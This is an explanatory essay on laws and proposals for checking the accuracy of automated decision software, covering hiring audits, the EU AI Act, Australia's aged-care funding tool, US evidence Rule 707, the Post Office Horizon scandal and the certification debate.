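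New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, but the audits don't have to measure accuracy. An auditor compares how often the software selects men and women, and members of different racial groups. Software that picked applicants at random would do very well on this test, because it would select every group at about the same rate, even though its choices would be unrelated to who could do the job. The law also sets no limit on how unequal the rates may be. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. Some of the others may not have needed one, since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

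### Continued monitoring

A test before launch can't detect later changes. The EU AI Act requires developers to collect performance data throughout the lifetime of their high-risk systems and to report serious incidents. Canada's directive and the American memorandum place similar duties on the departments that use the software, because they are usually the first to find out when something goes wrong.

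Since January 2025, California law has required health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary to review the software's performance periodically and revise it to "maximize accuracy and reliability". Only a doctor or other qualified clinician may refuse treatment as unnecessary. The law doesn't specify how often to review the software or how many refusals to check. An insurer could comply by studying only the refusals that patients appealed. The state could require a random sample of all refusals instead, without having to choose an acceptable error rate.

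### Proof when someone challenges a decision

Some laws rely mainly on the people affected to find mistakes. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, but it requires organisations to tell people about significant ones and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act doesn't entitle them to know the system's error rate. The ICO's guidance asks organisations to monitor statistical accuracy, but guidance is weaker than a statutory duty. A bill that Lord Clement-Jones introduced in 2024 would have made public authorities publish impact assessments of their automated systems, but it has not become law.

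In Australia the argument is about whether staff can correct an automated result at all. Since November 2025, assessors of older people who need help at home have entered their findings into a tool that assigns a level of funding. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), no human could override the algorithm for most of a year. Complaints led to an investigation by the Ombudsman, and pressure in the Senate then forced the government to allow overrides, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect". Disability groups fear the same problem in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, where the government plans to have software generate people's support budgets and staff reportedly won't be able to change them.

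The government has a reasonable argument for limiting overrides. If every assessor could change the result, two people with the same needs might get different funding, and most of the American judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse predictions when they overrode a tool. But allowing overrides only for obvious mistakes leaves less obvious ones uncorrected. If the tool put 1,000 people three funding levels too low and 10,000 people one level too low, assessors might correct most of the first group's levels and hardly any of the second's. To test whether wider discretion would help, the government could let assessors record their own level for a random sample of people and have an expert panel judge both the assessor's level and the tool's.

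The Australian government accepted the Robodebt commission's case for a legal framework for automated decisions and began consulting on one in late 2024, but as Kate Chaney MP points out, Australia still doesn't have one. Chaney, an independent, introduced a bill in September 2026 to cover automated decisions across the federal government. Her summary lists transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight with a power to override in high-risk decisions, and a fast right of review. It does not list accuracy testing. An agency could do all three things without anyone measuring how often its system was wrong, though reviews would reveal some mistakes.

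### Making decisions contestable

The most detailed proposals for challenging automated decisions come from a workshop of officials, technologists and advocates held in January 2024. Landau and colleagues drew 17 recommendations from it for US government systems that affect individuals:

- **Before building:** Agencies should tell the public, consider not automating at all, and make sure they could abandon the system later. They should start with low-risk projects to gain experience.
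- **During design:** They should choose techniques that the people affected can understand, and involve those people, their lawyers and frontline staff throughout. Tests should use real cases, and nobody in a test should end up worse off than under the old process.
- **When buying:** Contracts should require suppliers to make decisions contestable, and suppliers shouldn't be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrets. The same standards should bind states that run federal programmes and private companies whose scores the government uses.
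- **When deciding:** Each person should learn that software was involved, how it reached the result and what they would have to show to change it. The process must work for people with little money, education or English.
- **On appeal:** The agency must be able to reproduce the decision. It must also consider evidence that the software left out but the law treats as relevant.
- **Inside government:** Officials from agency heads to caseworkers need to understand the software's limits. Landau and colleagues also want central training, including for appeal judges, shared lessons between agencies and more research.

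In the workshop's example of the rule about evidence on appeal, the law entitles people to treatment that is a "medical necessity". If the software considers five signs of necessity, a patient must still be able to rely on a sixth on appeal. The rule would have helped applicants in South Africa who couldn't explain a deposit that the software had counted as income.

Appeals and tests find different mistakes. Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong, including false information about the person, software that misstates the law, an official who misreads the output, and a prediction that is one of the system's expected errors. The claimant is often the best person to spot false information, but nobody can tell from a single file that a system wrongly flags 15% of people with irregular earnings. Landau and colleagues rightly suggest that agencies treat a high rate of challenges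 as a warning, but a low rate does not mean a system is safe, as the few complaints to HMRC showed.

The reproducibility requirement would also rule out some newer software. When someone appeals, agencies would have to get the same output from the same input, and many language models give varying answers. An agency could save the original output, but that wouldn't show that the system would make the same decision again. Reproducibility also doesn't prove accuracy, since a faulty formula gives the same wrong answer every time.

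Landau and colleagues' recommendations built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The budget office's memorandum retains some of their ideas, requiring human review and appeals for high-impact AI. But the US has not adopted the binding standards they wanted on contestability itself.

### Rule 707 and machine evidence in court

A court can require proof of accuracy by refusing to admit an output as evidence until someone has shown that it is reliable. US federal judges already do this with expert testimony. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a method's known or potential error rate, but it set no maximum.

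The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, accepts in its May report that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to machine output presented without an expert witness. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition search and report the match without knowing how the software works. The committee published a first version of Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. This draft would have applied Rule 702's standards to any "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

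The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many objected to the word "machine". Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a campaigning law group, pointed out that any computer printout is literally machine-generated. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that trial lawyers worried about location data and surveillance footage, and that the American Bar Association thought the rule redundant. The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing the rule.

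Another objection, made in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), was that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence, presumably because it sets out a way to get such evidence admitted without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right, because a rule that imposes conditions on evidence parties can already offer is unlikely to let in more of it unless judges treat the conditions as a formality.

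The committee's redraft of May 2026 took up several of these points. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the party could offer other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". The new definition may be no narrower in practice, because it includes machine-based systems that make predictions for human-defined objectives, which could describe a spreadsheet that forecasts lost profits.

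Under the draft's accompanying note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, but could still admit it if an expert presents validation studies showing few errors. The party offering the evidence would have to prove its reliability on the balance of probabilities.

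A method can be reliable in this sense and still give an output that is probably wrong. Suppose software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, and police use it to compare a suspect's picture with 2 million driving licence photographs. It will match about 20 innocent people. Even if it also finds the culprit, any one match has only about a 1 in 21 chance of being right. A jury told that the software has a 0.001% false match rate could easily think the defendant was almost certainly guilty. The draft note suggests warning jurors that machine evidence can be wrong, but they would learn more from being told how many faces the software searched.

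In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before republishing the redraft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. When the committee met in Boston on 15 October, it began with a panel on deepfakes, a form of forged evidence, which is a separate problem (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Ontario is moving faster, and its civil courts were due to publish draft rules on AI-generated evidence in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

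Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University proposes a different solution, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises. Courts generally bar witnesses from repeating what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would also bar them from repeating AI output. An officer could not, for example, testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. The effect of Bellin's approach would also depend on the exceptions to the hearsay rule. American courts already admit many routine business records under one exception, and if it covered a company's automated scores, a judge might admit a score without hearing anything about its error rate.

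Rule 707 would affect few of the decisions discussed so far, whatever the committee decides. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply to bail or sentencing, where American judges use risk scores, or to most hearings inside government agencies. They also don't bind state courts, which handle the great majority of criminal cases.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which puts the burden on the party disputing its records. Until 2000, a party relying on computer records in a criminal case had to show that the machine was operating correctly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing this requirement in 1997 because it did little to expose errors and burdened prosecutors, who would have had to prove that every till and spreadsheet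 they relied on was sound.

The Post Office prosecutions showed the danger of relying on software without proof that it is accurate. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches repay it, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

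A defendant could defeat the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the error logs belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. The presumption also makes it easy to overlook base rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month a bug creates a false shortfall in one branch out of 10,000 and a subpostmaster's theft causes a real one in another. Horizon would be right about almost every branch, but half the shortfalls it reported would be false. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so the software's accuracy across all branches is very weak evidence that it was right in the case before the court.

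In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that any change exclude simpler material, such as text messages and breath-test readings, to avoid the burden that led to the repeal. A group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall had already proposed a compromise. A party relying on a system's records would first disclose the system's known bugs, error logs and security audits, and would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these gave reason for doubt. This would have helped the subpostmasters without requiring expert evidence for every till receipt. But the proposal works only if the system's owner keeps honest records, and the Post Office withheld information about bugs for years.

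### The case for certification and its critics

An independent certificate of accuracy could serve many of these purposes. A tester unconnected to the vendor would measure the system's error rate before use, buyers would see the figure, and a claimant or court could ask for it later. Buyers can't judge most software by looking at it, so without such figures a careful developer may lose sales to a cheaper rival that skipped the testing.

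Critics reply that nobody agrees how accurate a system should have to be. Britain certifies the machines that police use for breath tests, and each machine checks itself against a gas of known alcohol content before and after a suspect blows into it, but there is no equivalent sample of known fraud for testing a fraud-detection system. The right pass mark also depends on what a user does with the output. In the benefits example, 27% precision justified examining a claim but not stopping a payment, so a single pass mark would be either too strict for the first use or too lax for the second.

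Certificates don't need a universal pass mark, so this argument against one, though good, doesn't rule them out. A tester can certify the measured rates for a stated use and leave the agency to set its threshold and defend it in public. The EU AI Act's requirement to declare accuracy works roughly like this, although the developer usually supplies the figure. For uses common to many organisations, a regulator could also set a minimum. For example, it could forbid any agency to stop a payment on a flag alone unless more than half of such flags are right.

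Certificates also go out of date. An EU certificate for a biometric system can last four years, and Epic replaced its sepsis model after four. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a population can change while the software stays the same. If developers had to wait months for a new certificate after every update, some would delay improvements. American medical regulators partly solve this by letting developers of medical AI submit a plan of future changes and the tests each must pass. Updates within the plan then need no new approval. Checking accuracy after a change in the population still requires sampling recent cases.

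The danger that certification gives false reassurance is harder to answer. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was making breast implants from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland inspected the company's procedures but didn't test the implants. An AI certificate based on documents could fail in the same way.

Even an accurate certificate might make reviewers less careful, since the West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser when they heard that it had been extensively tested. Suppose a system makes 10,000 wrong flags a year and reviewers catch half of them, leaving 5,000. A better, certified version makes only 8,000, but reviewers now trust it more and catch only 30%, leaving 5,600. More people then suffer a wrong decision than before. Green objects that human oversight makes flawed systems look safe, and the same objection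 applies to certificates.

People should rely more on a system that is right more often, so the cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser would have been sensible if that adviser really had been better. An agency needs to know how the system and its reviewers perform together. Certifying bodies could require a test of this, using planted errors, for any system sold as having human oversight. None of the rules described above clearly requires anyone to measure what share of wrong outputs the reviewers catch.

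The last objection is cost. The test of 5,000 claims described earlier would cost about £750,000, which a town council with a few thousand claims a year couldn't afford. A certification rule might therefore stop small bodies from using software that would help them, or leave the market to a few large vendors. But councils often buy the same product. If 150 of them shared the cost of the main test, each would pay £5,000. Each could then investigate 200 of its own flags for about £30,000. If 54 were right, the council would know that the software's precision there was probably between 21% and 34%. That range is narrow enough to show that the council shouldn't stop payments on a flag alone.

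Some councils would find even £35,000 too much. They could still use the software to choose which claims to examine, and record whether each flag was right. Staff investigate the flags anyway, so recording the results would add almost no cost, and most councils would have their 200 cases within a year or two. They would still need the shared test to learn how many wrongly paid claims the system misses.
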